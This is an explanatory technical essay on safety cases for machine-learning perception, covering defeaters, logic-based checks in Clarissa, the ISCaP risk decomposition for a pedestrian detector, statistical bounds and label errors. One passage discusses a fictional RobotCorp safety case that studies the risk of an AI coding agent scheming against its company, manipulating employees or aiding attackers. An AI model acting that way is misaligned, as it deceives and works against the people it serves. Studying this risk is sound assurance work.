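The sign `:-` means "if", the commas mean "and", and the minus sign means that the defeater is false. Until someone refutes the defeater, the parent claim and every claim that depends on it stay unproved. If the doubt it raises is justified, the developers have to change the argument, and perhaps the system, or accept the doubt as a small remaining risk.

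A false sub-claim leaves its parent unsupported rather than false.

Varadarajan and colleagues illustrate this with a light. The light is OK if the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK, with a side claim that this list is complete. A reviewer attaches the defeater "missing cases", then makes it more specific by suggesting that each of the three parts might work now but soon wear out. To dismiss the doubt, the engineers have to refute all three possibilities. For the bulb, they point out that it is an LED labelled as lasting 10,000 hours.

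ASCE could keep track of wear only after someone had thought of it. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) compare the search for defeaters with the search for hazards in a system in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, but leave methods for finding defeaters to a separate document.

### Templates that carry known doubts

In Assurance 2.0, engineers draw on earlier experience through reusable pieces of argument called "theories". A theory states a general claim, the conditions for using it, the evidence that users must supply and the doubts that usually come up. In one example, the general claim is that a tool has analysed a program without running it and shown that the program has a certain property. Engineers who use the theory fill in the tool, the program and the property. They must then supply the evidence and, for each listed doubt, either refute it or explain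 why the remaining risk is acceptable.

Comparing a case with written rules restores some of the collective experience that a safety case loses when it isn't based on a standard. If someone wrote a theory about enlarging a detector's boxes, it could include the doubt "the labels may be smaller than the pedestrians". Every team that used the theory would then have to deal with that doubt, including teams that would never have thought of it.

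### Translating a case into rules

Honeywell, Adelard, the research institute SRI International and the University of Texas at Dallas built Clarissa. DARPA, the research agency of the American defence department, paid for it through its *Automated Rapid Certification Of Software* programme. The programme starts from the problem that the evidence for a piece of software can overwhelm human evaluators, whose evaluations may then be superficial, incomplete or far too slow. Bloomfield and Rushby say the toolset is now available from Adelard.

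Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, explain how Clarissa goes beyond the structure of a case. Users record each claim as an object, a property and an environment, by hand or with some help from a language model. Their main example is ArduCopter, open-source software that flies drones. The claim "ArduCopter software is fit for purpose in its intended environment" becomes:

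- Object: ArduCopter software
- Property: fit for purpose
- Environment: the intended environment

ASCE then translates the whole case into a logic program. In simplified form and without the environment, the top step of the ArduCopter case is:

```
fit_for_purpose(arducopter) :-
    has_overarching_properties(arducopter),
    explored_as_means_of_compliance(overarching_properties).
```

The first condition is the sub-claim and the second is the side claim. The "overarching properties" are three general requirements for aircraft software: the developers specified the right behaviour, the software behaves as specified, and anything else it does is acceptable.

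A solver called s(CASP) answers queries about this program by working backwards. To prove that the software is fit for purpose, it looks for a rule with that conclusion and tries to prove each condition in turn. If the query fails, the user runs its negation, and s(CASP) shows a tree of reasons that leads to the condition it couldn't prove.

The s(CASP) solver can find missing claims because its `not p` is true when nothing in the program proves `p`. PVS uses classical logic, in which the lack of a proof of `p` does not make `p` false, so it has no direct way to conclude that a case omits something.

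### Six checks

Murugesan and colleagues describe six checks:

| Check | What s(CASP) looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | A proof of the top claim, with no unresolved defeaters | ArduCopter is fit for purpose |
| Correct use of theories | A match between a theory and the place where engineers use it | A theory about software is applied to software, with every required property |
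| Consistency | Claims that a rule declares incompatible | "Has no vulnerabilities" and "has residual security risks" |
| Adequacy | Every property that a rule requires of an object | The software has all three overarching properties |
| Completeness | The same property for every object of one type | Every assessment of the drone is complete |
| Compatible theories | Theories that a rule declares incompatible | One theory is for assurance level C and another for level A |

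The justification check needs only the case itself, and the check on theories needs only the case and the theories. For the other four checks, someone has to write rules first, even to catch obvious contradictions. An earlier paper, *Semantic Analysis of Assurance Cases using s(CASP)* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2023), analyses a case which argues that a student called Tim is a safe driver. It points out that "good driver" and "bad driver" are opposites in English but not necessarily in logic. In s(CASP) they are two different names, so Tim can have both properties until a rule forbids it.

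The justification check has the same weakness as the structural check. It follows the steps people drew, so it would derive G1 from E1 and E2 if the diagram contained that step.

### What the checks found in the drone case

The adequacy rule for ArduCopter's top claim requires the properties `meets_intent`, `is_correct` and `innocuous`. In an example by Murugesan and colleagues, the case lacks `innocuous`, so the query fails, and the negated query returns a tree that shows the missing property. They included the example "for explanatory purposes", and the full case has a branch on unacceptable effects, so the example isn't evidence that the tool found a mistake the team had overlooked.

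Another adequacy rule concerns DO-178C, the aviation software standard. A case may claim that the software's tests conform to the standard only if it also contains these three properties:

- The test cases cover the requirements.
- The software passed them.
- The tests exercised enough of the program's structure.

The completeness rule requires every assessment of the drone to be finished. Its formal version describes a violation, namely an assessment for which nothing in the case proves completion:

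```
assessment(X), not process_complete(X)
```

When Murugesan and colleagues ran this check, s(CASP) identified the security assessment as the one without the property. This could mean that nobody had finished the assessment, or that someone had but forgot to record it in ASCE. The solver's output doesn't show which, and Murugesan and colleagues don't say. Either way, an evaluator would want to know about the gap, and searching a large case for such gaps by hand would be tedious.

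People also recorded defeaters throughout the ArduCopter case. Varadarajan and colleagues report that most of these concerned inadequate justifications and claims that needed more evidence. The s(CASP) solver cannot detect weak justifications, because the English explanation beside a step does not affect its result.

The Clarissa team also tried the toolset on industrial avionics and nuclear reactor cases. Murugesan and colleagues report "positive feedback" from people who write and evaluate safety cases. They don't say how many defects the checks found in these cases, how many of them reviewers had missed, or how many alarms were false. Their paper shows that the checks run on realistic cases, but not how much they improve those cases.

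The strongest argument for written rules may be that engineers can rerun them on every new version of a case, although Murugesan and colleagues acknowledge that writing an adequacy rule takes a good understanding of the field. Varadarajan and colleagues constructed an example in which a software update brought in a library with a known security hole. An automatic analysis of the code gave a new result, and Clarissa generated a defeater and attached it to the claim that had relied on the old result. Like the Toronto group's analysis of changes, such a set-up could flag a detector's old test results after retraining.

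### A rule for the pedestrian detector

Suppose that the shuttle's engineers want an adequacy rule for claims about enlarged boxes. They might start with the two things that Cheng and colleagues first thought of:

```
adequate(D) :-
    training_data_represent_odd(D),
    boxes_cover_labels(D).
```

Here *D* stands for any detector. The case contains both properties, so when the engineers query `adequate(shuttle_detector)`, s(CASP) returns yes, even though the case has no evidence that the labels are right.

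Now suppose that one of the engineers has worked with bad labels before and adds a line:

```
adequate(D) :-
    training_data_represent_odd(D),
    boxes_cover_labels(D),
    labels_accurate(D).
```

The same query fails and its negation succeeds. The explanation leads to `labels_accurate(shuttle_detector)`, which nothing in the case proves. The solver detects that this evidence is missing only because the engineer already knew that a case like this needs it.

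PVS needed no rule about labels, because the proof of G1 could not succeed until a premise connected the labels to the pedestrians. Its users only had to state the goal precisely enough to distinguish the pedestrian from the label; they did not have to know in advance that labels were a problem.

Comparing a case with a written rule can also reveal a gap that the proof missed. In the PVS file, the network always draws a box for the pedestrian, so no proof attempt could expose the lack of evidence about pedestrians whom the network overlooks. A tool would find that gap at once if an adequacy rule included the line `finds_every_pedestrian(D)`. This works however the engineers modelled the detector, as long as the rule's author thought of missed pedestrians.

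A property's name can also hide a problem. An auditor might record `labels_accurate` if each label has an IoU of at least 0.5 with a more careful second label, because engineers judge detectors this way. In the earlier countermodel, the label ran from 10 to 20 and the pedestrian from 10 to 24. If their heights match, the IoU is 10/14, or about 0.71, so the label passes the audit. The case then contains `labels_accurate` and satisfies the rule, but E3 is false because part of the pedestrian is outside the label. An auditor who read the formula for E3 would see that the label has to cover the whole pedestrian.

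Completeness rules have the same limits. The engineers could list the lighting conditions and require a test for each:

```
lighting(X), not tested(X)
```

If the list contains day, dusk and night, the solver reports that nobody has tested the detector at dusk. If the list omits dusk, the solver reports no problem. The Lean proof would have missed dusk in the same way if the engineers had listed the lighting conditions by name.

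### Would the top claim follow if every premise held?

Engineers can ask a more modest question about an unfinished case, which is whether its premises would be enough to support the top claim if they were all true. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, do this in an Assurance 2.0 case from August. The case concerns RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that work alongside people, which wants an AI coding agent to write some of its software. It is not about perception. It examines in most detail the danger that the agent might scheme, meaning that it secretly pursues aims that conflict with the company's. The top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months.

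Much of the evidence doesn't exist yet, and Barrett and colleagues don't expect the current draft to be logically valid. The strongest analysis they consider possible at this stage is to check whether the top claim would follow if the assumptions and side claims were true, the evidence satisfactory and every defeater resolved. They did this for an earlier version of the case but name no tool for it, and they list logical evaluation among the tasks that would benefit from tools. The check is worth doing before anyone pays for tests, because good evidence can't repair an argument that fails it.

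The team also collected 18 defeaters from the attempt to show that the argument was valid, an existing safety case for the AI model, a brainstorming session and the drafting itself. One challenges a side claim that four properties of the code review are enough to make it effective. That claim holds only if no single failure can undermine several of the properties at once.

A scheming agent is somewhat like a disloyal employee, so the team compared the case with guidance on insider risk from Britain's National Protective Security Authority. They noticed that the case did not consider an agent that manipulates employees. It had also left agents that help outside attackers to a separate case about misuse. The team made this comparison by hand, but it has the same logic as an adequacy rule. It worked because the guidance came from another field. Engineers who write both a case and its rules will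 probably leave the same things out of both.

The published draft also contains a gap that none of Clarissa's rules would reveal unless someone wrote one about numbers. The draft divides the permitted risk among its claims:

- All unacceptable harm: less than 1 in 10,000
  - Harm that involves human malice: less than 1 in 20,000
  - Harm without human malice: less than 1 in 20,000
    - Mistakes by the agent: less than 1 in 40,000
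    - Scheming by the agent: less than 1 in 40,000
      - Through the robots' software: less than 1 in 40,000
      - Through any other route: "an acceptable residual risk"

The risk limits add up correctly until the last step. Scheming may contribute at most 1 in 40,000 in total, but the claim about the robots' software allows that much by itself, and the claim about other routes gives no number. Suppose the risk is 1 in 50,000 through the software and another 1 in 50,000 through other routes. The software claim would be true, and the company might well accept the other risk, but the two add up to 1 in 25,000, which is over the limit for scheming.

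Barrett and colleagues note that they haven't yet set the allocations for this step. If they had overlooked this, ASCE's structural check would still have accepted the step, because it ignores the numbers inside a claim. An adequacy rule requiring both sub-claims would also have accepted it, because both are present. A prover given the probabilities as formulas would have failed to prove the sum, because no premise limits the second number.

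## How is the argument checked when the detector is allowed to fail sometimes?

RobotCorp's draft divides one permitted risk among several claims, and the safety case for a real pedestrian detector has to do the same. No detector finds every pedestrian, so a proof that assumes one does cannot support that case. According to *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Perception Functions* (2022), the latest standards for automated driving require manufacturers to define and argue for both quantitative and qualitative acceptance criteria.

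When the detector is allowed to fail sometimes, the premises become limits on how often something goes wrong. The argument is valid if keeping every lower-level rate within its limit guarantees that the crash rate stays within its own. Salay and colleagues at the University of Waterloo in Canada and the Japanese car-parts maker DENSO developed a template for such arguments, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP). It starts from a limit on crashes caused by misperception and breaks that limit down into error rates that testers can measure on single frames. ISCaP thus provides the reasoning from component to system that the earlier template for autonomous vehicles left out.

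### From crashes to single frames

One wrong frame rarely causes a crash. If the detector misses a stopped car for a tenth of a second, the vehicle can brake slightly harder afterwards. ISCaP therefore describes each danger as a hazardous misperception pattern *H*, which has two parts. *S* is a situation in which misperception could cause a crash, such as coming up behind a stopped car. *M* is a sequence of errors bad enough to cause one. *H* occurs when *M* happens during *S*.

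The derivation begins by sorting crashes by pattern. "Crash" here means a crash caused by misperception, and the probabilities refer to a randomly chosen moment of driving:

$$P(\text{crash}) = P(\text{crash} \land \text{no listed } H) + \sum_i P(\text{crash} \land H_i)$$

This is correct as long as no crash counts under two patterns, so Salay and colleagues make every overlap a separate pattern. Engineers can treat the limit on the left as a risk budget and divide it among the patterns, reserving some for crashes that fit no pattern.

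Each pattern's share is a product of three probabilities:

$$P(\text{crash} \land H_i) = P(\text{crash} \mid S_i, M_i) \times P(M_i \mid S_i) \times P(S_i)$$

The vertical bar means "given". From left to right, the factors are the crash rate, the misperception rate and the exposure, which is how often the situation arises. Retraining the detector mainly changes the misperception rate. It affects the exposure only if the vehicle plans around the detector's weaknesses, for instance by avoiding busy roads.

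Rain, glare and crowds can make a detector much worse without changing what the vehicle ought to do. ISCaP therefore splits the misperception rate by such conditions, written *W*:

$$P(M_i \mid S_i) = \sum_j P(M_i \mid S_i, W_j) \times P(W_j \mid S_i)$$

The formula uses the probability of rain during the situation, which may differ from the local weather average. Suppose it rains 10% of the time, but 60% of approaches on a slippery road happen in rain. If the dangerous error sequence occurs in 1% of wet approaches and 0.01% of dry ones, its correct rate on slippery roads is about 0.6%. Using the weather average would give about 0.1%. To justify using the average, a machine-checked proof would need a premise that rain and slipperiness are independent, which is plainly false.

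The remaining step is to relate sequences to single frames, because *M* describes a sequence while testers score a detector frame by frame. ISCaP uses a "linking expression", a formula that bounds the probability of the sequence in terms of the error rate per frame. The right formula depends on why the errors occur.

### Coming up behind a stopped car

Salay and colleagues tried the template on a vehicle that approaches a stationary car at 40 kilometres per hour and should stop 4 metres behind it. The detector was PointPillars, a neural network that finds objects in the point clouds produced by lidar, a laser scanner. They used physics and simulation to work out that the shortest dangerous interruption of braking lasts 0.48 seconds. In that worst case, the vehicle is 19.65 metres from the car when the interruption begins, and it accelerates until it brakes again.

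At ten frames per second, 0.48 seconds is five frames. But the vehicle also has a tracker, software that follows objects from frame to frame, and the tracker gives up on a car only after the detector has missed it nine times in a row. A crash therefore takes at least 14 missed frames, out of at most 55 in the whole approach. If *p* is the miss rate per frame and the misses are independent, the linking expression is:

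$$P(M \mid S, W) \le \sum_{l=14}^{55} \binom{55}{l}\, p^{\,l} (1-p)^{55-l}$$

Unlike recall, this miss rate counts only misses of the car directly ahead.

The test frames came from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. Salay and colleagues separated out crowded scenes, those with more than ten objects within 40 metres, because they expected more misses there.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
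|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit on the miss rate (99% interval) | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Resulting limit on 14 or more misses per approach | 0.0000115 | 0.00206 |
| Upper limit on the share of such scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |

Multiplying the last two rows and adding the results gives about 0.0001, or one dangerous sequence in 10,000 approaches. Salay and colleagues conservatively assumed that every such sequence ends in a crash. To estimate exposure, they assumed a stopped car at every intersection and an intersection every 500 metres. The vehicle covers 1.11 metres per frame, so the chance that a given frame ends such an approach is 1.11 / 500, or 0.0022. Multiplying this by 0.0001 gives the final limit of 2.2 × 10<sup>−7</sup>.

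That probability applies to each tenth of a second of driving, so it is less reassuring than it looks. One crash in 10,000 approaches, with an approach every 500 metres, is one crash every 5,000 kilometres, or about 320 per million miles. The earlier template's sample limit was 89 per million miles for the whole vehicle. The study was a demonstration of the method, and nobody proposed to put this detector on the road, but a safety case could easily contain the same small number without its unit. In a prover, someone would have to define what one trial is before stating the claim.

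Nearly 90% of the limit comes from crowded scenes, even though the detector did slightly better in them. It missed 3 of the 67 crowded frames, and such a small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the team had tested 1,479 crowded frames and found the same miss rate, the limit on 14 misses would have dropped from 0.00206 to about 0.000003. More test data would have improved this safety case faster than a better network.

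The result also depends on where the vehicle drives. In a city centre where 20% of the approaches are crowded, the same detector would have a limit about four times as high. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) recommends the stricter target of keeping the risk below the tolerated level throughout a range of possible scenario frequencies. In ISCaP, the engineers could repeat the sum for each region they want to serve.

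### Claims that exist only to close gaps

Some of ISCaP's claims allow for incomplete lists. The residual claim, for example, limits the crashes that fit no listed pattern. Salay and colleagues suggest basing this limit on the 0.6% of reported light-vehicle crashes that an American catalogue of pre-crash scenarios does not cover. They note that this assumes crashes by human drivers are a guide to crashes by automated vehicles. The 0.6% is a share of crashes, so the engineers would have to multiply it by a crash rate before adding it to the other limits.

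ISCaP also includes a necessity claim that, in situation *S*, misperception causes a crash only if the sequence *M* occurs. For the stopped car, this means that fewer than 14 misses never lead to a crash.

The necessity claim seems redundant at first, because the first equation already assigns every crash without a listed pattern to the remainder, whatever the situation. If engineers gave a prover this equation and a limit on the remainder, the proof would succeed without the necessity claim, as Rushby's method of switching off premises would show.

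The evidence used to limit the remainder can leave out crashes that belong in it. For example, the detector might find the stopped car in all 55 frames but place it one lane to the left, so the vehicle drives on and hits it. The detector missed nothing, so this crash doesn't fit the pattern and belongs in the remainder. But a stopped car ahead is one of the listed situations, so the crash falls within the catalogue's 99.4%, and a limit based on the other 0.6% doesn't account for it.

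Splitting the remainder makes the problem visible:

$$\begin{aligned}P(\text{crash} \land \text{no listed } H) \le\ & P(\text{crash} \land \text{no listed } S) \\ & + \sum_i P(\text{crash} \land S_i \land \neg M_i)\end{aligned}$$

The catalogue supports a limit on crashes in unlisted situations, and the necessity claim makes all the other terms zero. A proof that starts from this version needs both, so it can't be completed if the necessity claim is missing. In the shorter version, the limit on the remainder is a single premise, and a prover can't detect that the evidence covers only part of that premise. Cheng and colleagues' argument had a similar fault because it used evidence about labels to support a claim about pedestrians.

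The case study considers only missed detections. It assumes that the vehicle perceives everything else about a detected car correctly, which rules out the misplaced car. It also leaves the residual limit as an unknown, so its conclusion is "the residual plus 2.2 × 10<sup>−7</sup>". The number alone is a limit for one type of error in one situation.

In ISCaP, any scene that meets none of the listed conditions counts as "nominal", so the list covers every scene by definition, and no proof obligation can fail the way one did for dusk in the Lean example. If nobody listed low sun, frames with low sun count as nominal, and the calculated rate is right only if the nominal test frames include low sun about as often as it occurs on the road.

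### How many frames are enough?

A measured miss rate is only an estimate, so ISCaP adds a margin for sampling error. With *m* as the measured rate and *N* as the number of test frames, the upper limit is:

$$m + z\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{N}}$$

Salay and colleagues use *z* = 2.58 for a 99% confidence interval. If a detector makes 20 hazardous errors in 10,000 frames, *m* is 0.002 and the margin is 0.00115, so the limit is 0.00315.

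This formula is an approximation, and it fails when errors are rare, which is what developers hope for. With no errors in 10,000 frames, *m* is zero, the margin is zero and so is the limit. The formula would give the same result after ten frames. An exact calculation asks how high the true rate *p* could be if an error-free test still had a 5% chance of happening:

$$(1-p)^{10{,}000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10{,}000} \approx 0.0003$$

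At 95% confidence, the detector may therefore fail in up to 3 of every 10,000 frames. At the stricter confidence level for *z* = 2.58, the limit is about 5 in 10,000.

The approximation also affects the crowded scenes in the case study. Salay and colleagues consider it acceptable for more than 30 frames, but its accuracy also depends on the number of misses, and there were only three. An exact calculation at the same confidence level gives an upper limit of about 15.4% on the miss rate, instead of 11.0%. This raises the limit on the probability of 14 or more misses from 0.00206 to about 0.037, and makes the final crash limit about 16 times as high. Lean could have checked every step that follows from the 11.0% figure without revealing this error.

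For an error-free test at 95% confidence, the number of frames needed is roughly three divided by the target rate:

| Target miss rate | Independent frames needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million |

A single miss raises these numbers by more than half. The table also shows the advantage of testing frames and calculating the rest. To show directly that at most one approach in 10,000 contains a dangerous sequence, the team would have needed about 30,000 approaches with no such sequence. The linking expression allowed them to use 1,546 frames instead.

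Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, try to learn more from each test input. They put an upper bound on the probability that a classifier gets a random input wrong, with inputs drawn according to the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input will occur in use. They combine this profile with tests of whether the network's output stays the same when the input changes slightly. The bound covers all misclassifications, including harmless ones. They use hazard studies and fault trees, which are diagrams of how component failures combine, to connect the bound to a safety target for the whole system.

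### Frames that fail together

The linking expression treats the detector's result in each frame as independent of the others, but consecutive frames show nearly the same scene. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that if the detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably keep missing that car.

Suppose that one stopped car in 1,000 is invisible to the detector, perhaps because it is under a tarpaulin. A test with 1,479 frames would contain one or two frames of such a car, which would raise the measured miss rate by about 0.1 percentage points. Nobody would notice, because the margin for sampling error is 1.5 points. But on the road, at least one approach in 1,000 would contain a dangerous sequence, which is ten times the limit in the case study.

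The conservative assumptions don't help much against this. ISCaP counts any 14 misses as dangerous, although a single long interruption takes 14 misses in a row. With independent misses at a rate of 6.7%, the probability of 14 in a row during the approach is about 1.4 × 10<sup>−15</sup>. The limit in the case study, 0.0000115, is billions of times higher, but this margin depends on the misses being independent. The detector misses the car under the tarpaulin in all 55 frames, so it makes no difference there whether the 14 misses have to be consecutive.

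ISCaP allows a different linking expression for each condition. In rain, errors in separate frames might be independent, whereas a reflective surface will probably keep causing the same error. Salay and colleagues suggest treating typical and atypical cars separately, which would require measuring how common the atypical cars are. Showing that fewer than one stopped car in 10,000 is invisible to the detector takes about 30,000 different cars, so this would bring back most of the testing that the linking expression saved.

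Correlation also makes a test set less informative than its size suggests. If it consists of clips with *k* frames each, and *ρ* is the correlation between errors in the same clip, the number of independent frames that would give as much information is roughly:

$$\frac{N}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

For 10,000 frames from 200 clips of 50 frames, with *ρ* = 0.5, the effective sample size is about 390. An error-free result would then support an upper limit of about 0.8% on the error rate, rather than the 0.03% that 10,000 independent frames would support.

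### A metric that counts the wrong frames

The preprint of the ISCaP paper appears to contain a slip in the definition of its central metric. For each test frame, *x* is the input, *y* the correct output and *C*(*x*) the detector's output. The set *f*(*y*) contains all outputs that count as a hazardous error when *y* is correct. The printed definition is, in slightly simplified notation:

$$m = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{(x,y)} \mathbf{1}\big[C(x) \notin f(y)\big]$$

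The bracket is 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the frames without a hazardous error, and *m* is their share of all frames. A few lines later, Salay and colleagues use *m* to estimate the probability of a hazardous error, which requires ∈ instead of ∉. The case study's results follow correctly from miss rates of 5.2% and 4.5%, so the mistake seems to affect only the definition.

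Declaring types would probably not have exposed the mistake. A success rate and an error rate are both numbers between 0 and 1, and the margin for sampling error is the same for both, because swapping *m* and 1 − *m* leaves *m*(1 − *m*) unchanged. The engineers could declare separate types for the two rates, but an author who believes the formula defines an error rate will give it the error-rate type.

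A proof about the metric would have exposed the slip. The argument needs *m* to equal the true error rate *p* on average, over test frames drawn at random from the right conditions. With the printed definition, the average is 1 − *p*, so the attempt would end at this open goal:

```
⊢ 1 - p = p
```

That is false for every error rate except one half. The engineers would notice this only if they formalised the metric itself. If they entered "the miss rate is at most 0.067" as a premise, the prover would never receive the metric's definition.

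A proof can succeed even when a definition is wrong. *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (2026), which introduces a library of theorems for verifying computer-controlled physical systems, warns that a slight change to a definition can make a wrong statement provable. If someone had also defined *f*(*y*) as the set of acceptable outputs, the two reversals would cancel out and the proof would succeed. A tester who then read *f*(*y*) as the set of hazardous outputs would still count the wrong frames.

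A team that programmed the printed definition would soon notice the problem, because PointPillars would score 94.8% and the linking expression would turn this into a near certainty of 14 misses. A detector that missed the car in 98% of frames would score 0.02 and appear excellent, but such a detector would be very unlikely to reach a safety case.

### Probability inside a theorem prover

ISCaP's derivation is ordinary mathematics on paper, and nothing in it is beyond a modern prover. A formal version for the stopped car might look like this, with "crash" restricted to crashes from missed detections:

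```
misses in different frames are independent
miss rate ≤ 0.067 in ordinary scenes
miss rate ≤ 0.110 in crowded scenes
share of ordinary scenes ≤ 0.973
share of crowded scenes ≤ 0.043
no crash with fewer than 14 misses in at most 55 frames
⊢ P(crash | approach) ≤ 0.0001
```

Independence and necessity are now listed as explicit assumptions alongside the measured rates, so a reviewer can question them. The four measured limits are still uncertain, although the proof treats them as facts. If each has a 0.5% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one is too low is at most 2%. Salay and colleagues say that their template needs to treat this kind of confidence more systematically.

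A Lean proof in another field already has this form. *The verifier side of speculative window decoding* (2026) bounds the probability that a local mistake spreads in software that corrects errors in noisy data. Lean checks that if the problem reduces to counting faulty paths, and there aren't too many paths, this probability is at most *Bq<sup>W</sup>*, which shrinks exponentially as the distance *W* grows. The paper states as an explicit hypothesis that the real decoder allows this reduction, and supports it with measurements. The statement had to be probabilistic because a simpler hypothesis, that a small disturbance never has effects beyond a fixed distance, turned out to be false under noise.

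Lean can list the axioms that a proof relies on, and for this theorem it lists only the three standard ones. The measured hypothesis isn't on the list because it is part of the theorem's statement, not an axiom. An assessor who read only the list could think that the result assumes nothing about the decoder, so assessors need to read the theorem as well. In the PVS file for the pedestrian detector, by contrast, the premises were axioms.

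Such proofs still take manual work. *Formal Reasoning about Performance Models* (2026) presents Leonides, a tool that generates proof obligations about probabilistic models in Lean and tries to prove them automatically. Users sometimes have to supply their own lemmas about probability distributions, which general-purpose automatic solvers handle badly. Proofs about ISCaP's sums and products would be easier, but proofs about a formula for correlated frames might not be.

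*Beyond Natural Language* (2026) introduces a language for scientific arguments that separates certified arithmetic from empirical support, which later evidence may overturn. In an ISCaP case, the binomial sum would be certified arithmetic, while the miss rates and the independence of frames would be empirical support. The paper tested the language's checker by disabling parts of it and running it on 655 inputs. The checker accepted 18 more programs with incomplete support when it no longer checked that every obligation had been met, and 5 more when it no longer checked for required objections. This confirms that the checks catch such faults in test programs, but the test did not measure how often the faults occur in real arguments.

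*ScenicProver* (2025) is more closely related to driving. It is a framework for probabilistically verifying systems with learned components, part by part.

Engineers could also use a probabilistic model checker for part of the argument. It computes the probability of an outcome from a model of states and random transitions. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), a review, describes how engineers use this method to assess safety integrity levels, which set acceptable failure rates. In an early example, they checked two airbag system designs against the relevant safety standards and identified what caused the violations. For the stopped car, the states could record how many frames in a row the detector has missed, so the model checker would no longer have to treat 14 scattered misses as a crash. The model could also include a small chance, at the start of each approach, that the car is one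 the detector always misses. If the engineers left out that chance, the model checker would still calculate correctly from the model it was given, but the result would be close to 1.4 × 10<sup>−15</sup>.

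## What has to be established about the network outside the proof?

Any proof about a detector leaves premises that people have to support by other means. For the campus shuttle, the most important ones are these:

| Premise | What could show that it is true |
|---|---|
| The labels match the people in the scene | Independent annotators label a sample again |
| The images represent the ODD | New recordings from the shuttle's camera, on its own routes, in every season |
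| The detector does as well on the road as in the test | Tests on new images, proofs about the network, records from service |
| The shuttle runs the software that the team tested | A comparison of files, and of outputs on the shuttle's own computer |
| The planner uses the boxes as the argument assumes | Code review, tests or a formal proof |

Engineers have long experience in checking ordinary software, such as the planner. They have much less in checking labels, images and trained weights.

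### Labels that leave people out

In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) measured how complete the labels are in four public datasets, including two of street scenes, KITTI and Cityscapes. Annotators first put a point on everything that might be an object. They made three passes, with the earlier points visible, and added what was missing. Others then drew a box for each point, and at least 11 people judged what each box contained. The number of labelled objects rose from 39,597 to 63,348 in KITTI, and from 62,649 to 65,856 in Cityscapes.

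Experts also searched a sample of images for unlabeled objects. They estimated that the original labels leave out 41.5% of the visible objects in KITTI and 11.1% in Cityscapes. The new labels still leave out 11.6% and 3.8%, respectively.

The KITTI figure overstates the problem for a safety case, because it includes regions that the original annotators had marked "don't care" and many of the missing objects are small. Penquitt and colleagues also did a second count, limited to objects at least 40 pixels high whose class was fairly certain. In KITTI, the missing objects in this count amount to 2.4% of the original labels, and another 5.5% of the boxes are badly placed. In Cityscapes, the figures are 3.6% and 2.1%. These figures cover all classes of object; for pedestrians alone, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) reports at least 18% missing or inaccurate annotations in KITTI.

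Cheng and colleagues' premise E3, that every training label covers the pedestrian, would almost certainly be false for labels like these. Some of the badly placed boxes may be too large rather than too small, but it is very unlikely that all of them are.

Missing labels also make test results look too good. In the earlier example, the detector found 970 of 1,000 labelled pedestrians. Suppose the images show another 24 people without labels, and the detector misses half of them. It has then missed 42 of 1,024 people, which is a miss rate of 4.1% instead of 3%. The detector may well do worse on the unlabelled people than on the labelled ones, because the shadow or parked car that hid them from the annotators also hides them from the network. Penquitt and colleagues found that better labels changed the detectors' scores but mostly didn't change their ranking, so incomplete labels are usually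 good enough for choosing a detector but not for a safety case, which needs the actual miss rate.

An audit of the labels can itself be biased, because people who are unsure tend to accept a suggested answer. Penquitt and colleagues measured this effect by having some objects judged without a suggested class. It was clear in one collection of everyday photographs and weak or absent in KITTI. Auditors should therefore label the sample without seeing the existing boxes. Software that searches for label errors can't replace human auditors yet, since it missed up to 66% of the errors in the 2025 work on KITTI.

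### The same network in another country

A team can label every image correctly and still have chosen the wrong images. Two researchers in Timișoara, Romania, trained small networks to classify German traffic signs, then tested them on signs from other countries. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) reprint the results in their report on an annual contest for verification software, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The most accurate network classified 96.45% of the German signs correctly, 88.17% of the Belgian ones and 81.50% of the Chinese ones.

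The foreign test sets contained only types of sign that also exist in the German set, yet the network's error rate more than tripled in Belgium and rose about fivefold in China. These networks date from 2023 and classify signs already cropped out of photographs, so the size of the increase is weak evidence about how a current pedestrian detector would perform. But an assessor who saw only the German test result would have had no sign of the problem. Setting aside more German images for testing wouldn't have helped, because those images would have the same gaps as the training images.

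Because the shuttle's ODD is narrow, the engineers can record the roads where the shuttle will drive, with the camera it will use, and compare the share of wet, crowded or low-sun scenes in their data with the share on campus. Developers of vision-based landing systems often publish too little for outsiders to make such a comparison. According to *LARD 2.0* (2026), which introduces a dataset for runway detection, they typically use proprietary data or a single simulator and rarely describe the ODD in detail.

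Even good evidence about the ODD goes out of date. Rueß and Burton (2022) point out in *Safe AI* that a system's operating conditions can shift after its design. If half the students start riding electric scooters next year, the shuttle will meet people who stand upright and move at 20 kilometres per hour, and the test set may contain no examples of them. Dong and colleagues, whose reliability method was covered under failure rates, therefore suggest that developers keep estimating the important parameters while the system is in service.

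### Proving something about every image in a region

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) observes that the assurance of a neural network often consists only of tests on images kept out of training, even though the aviation standard DO-178C holds that testing alone cannot show the absence of errors. The paper proposes examining the features that a landing network computes internally, but acknowledges that fully explaining a modern network this way is infeasible.

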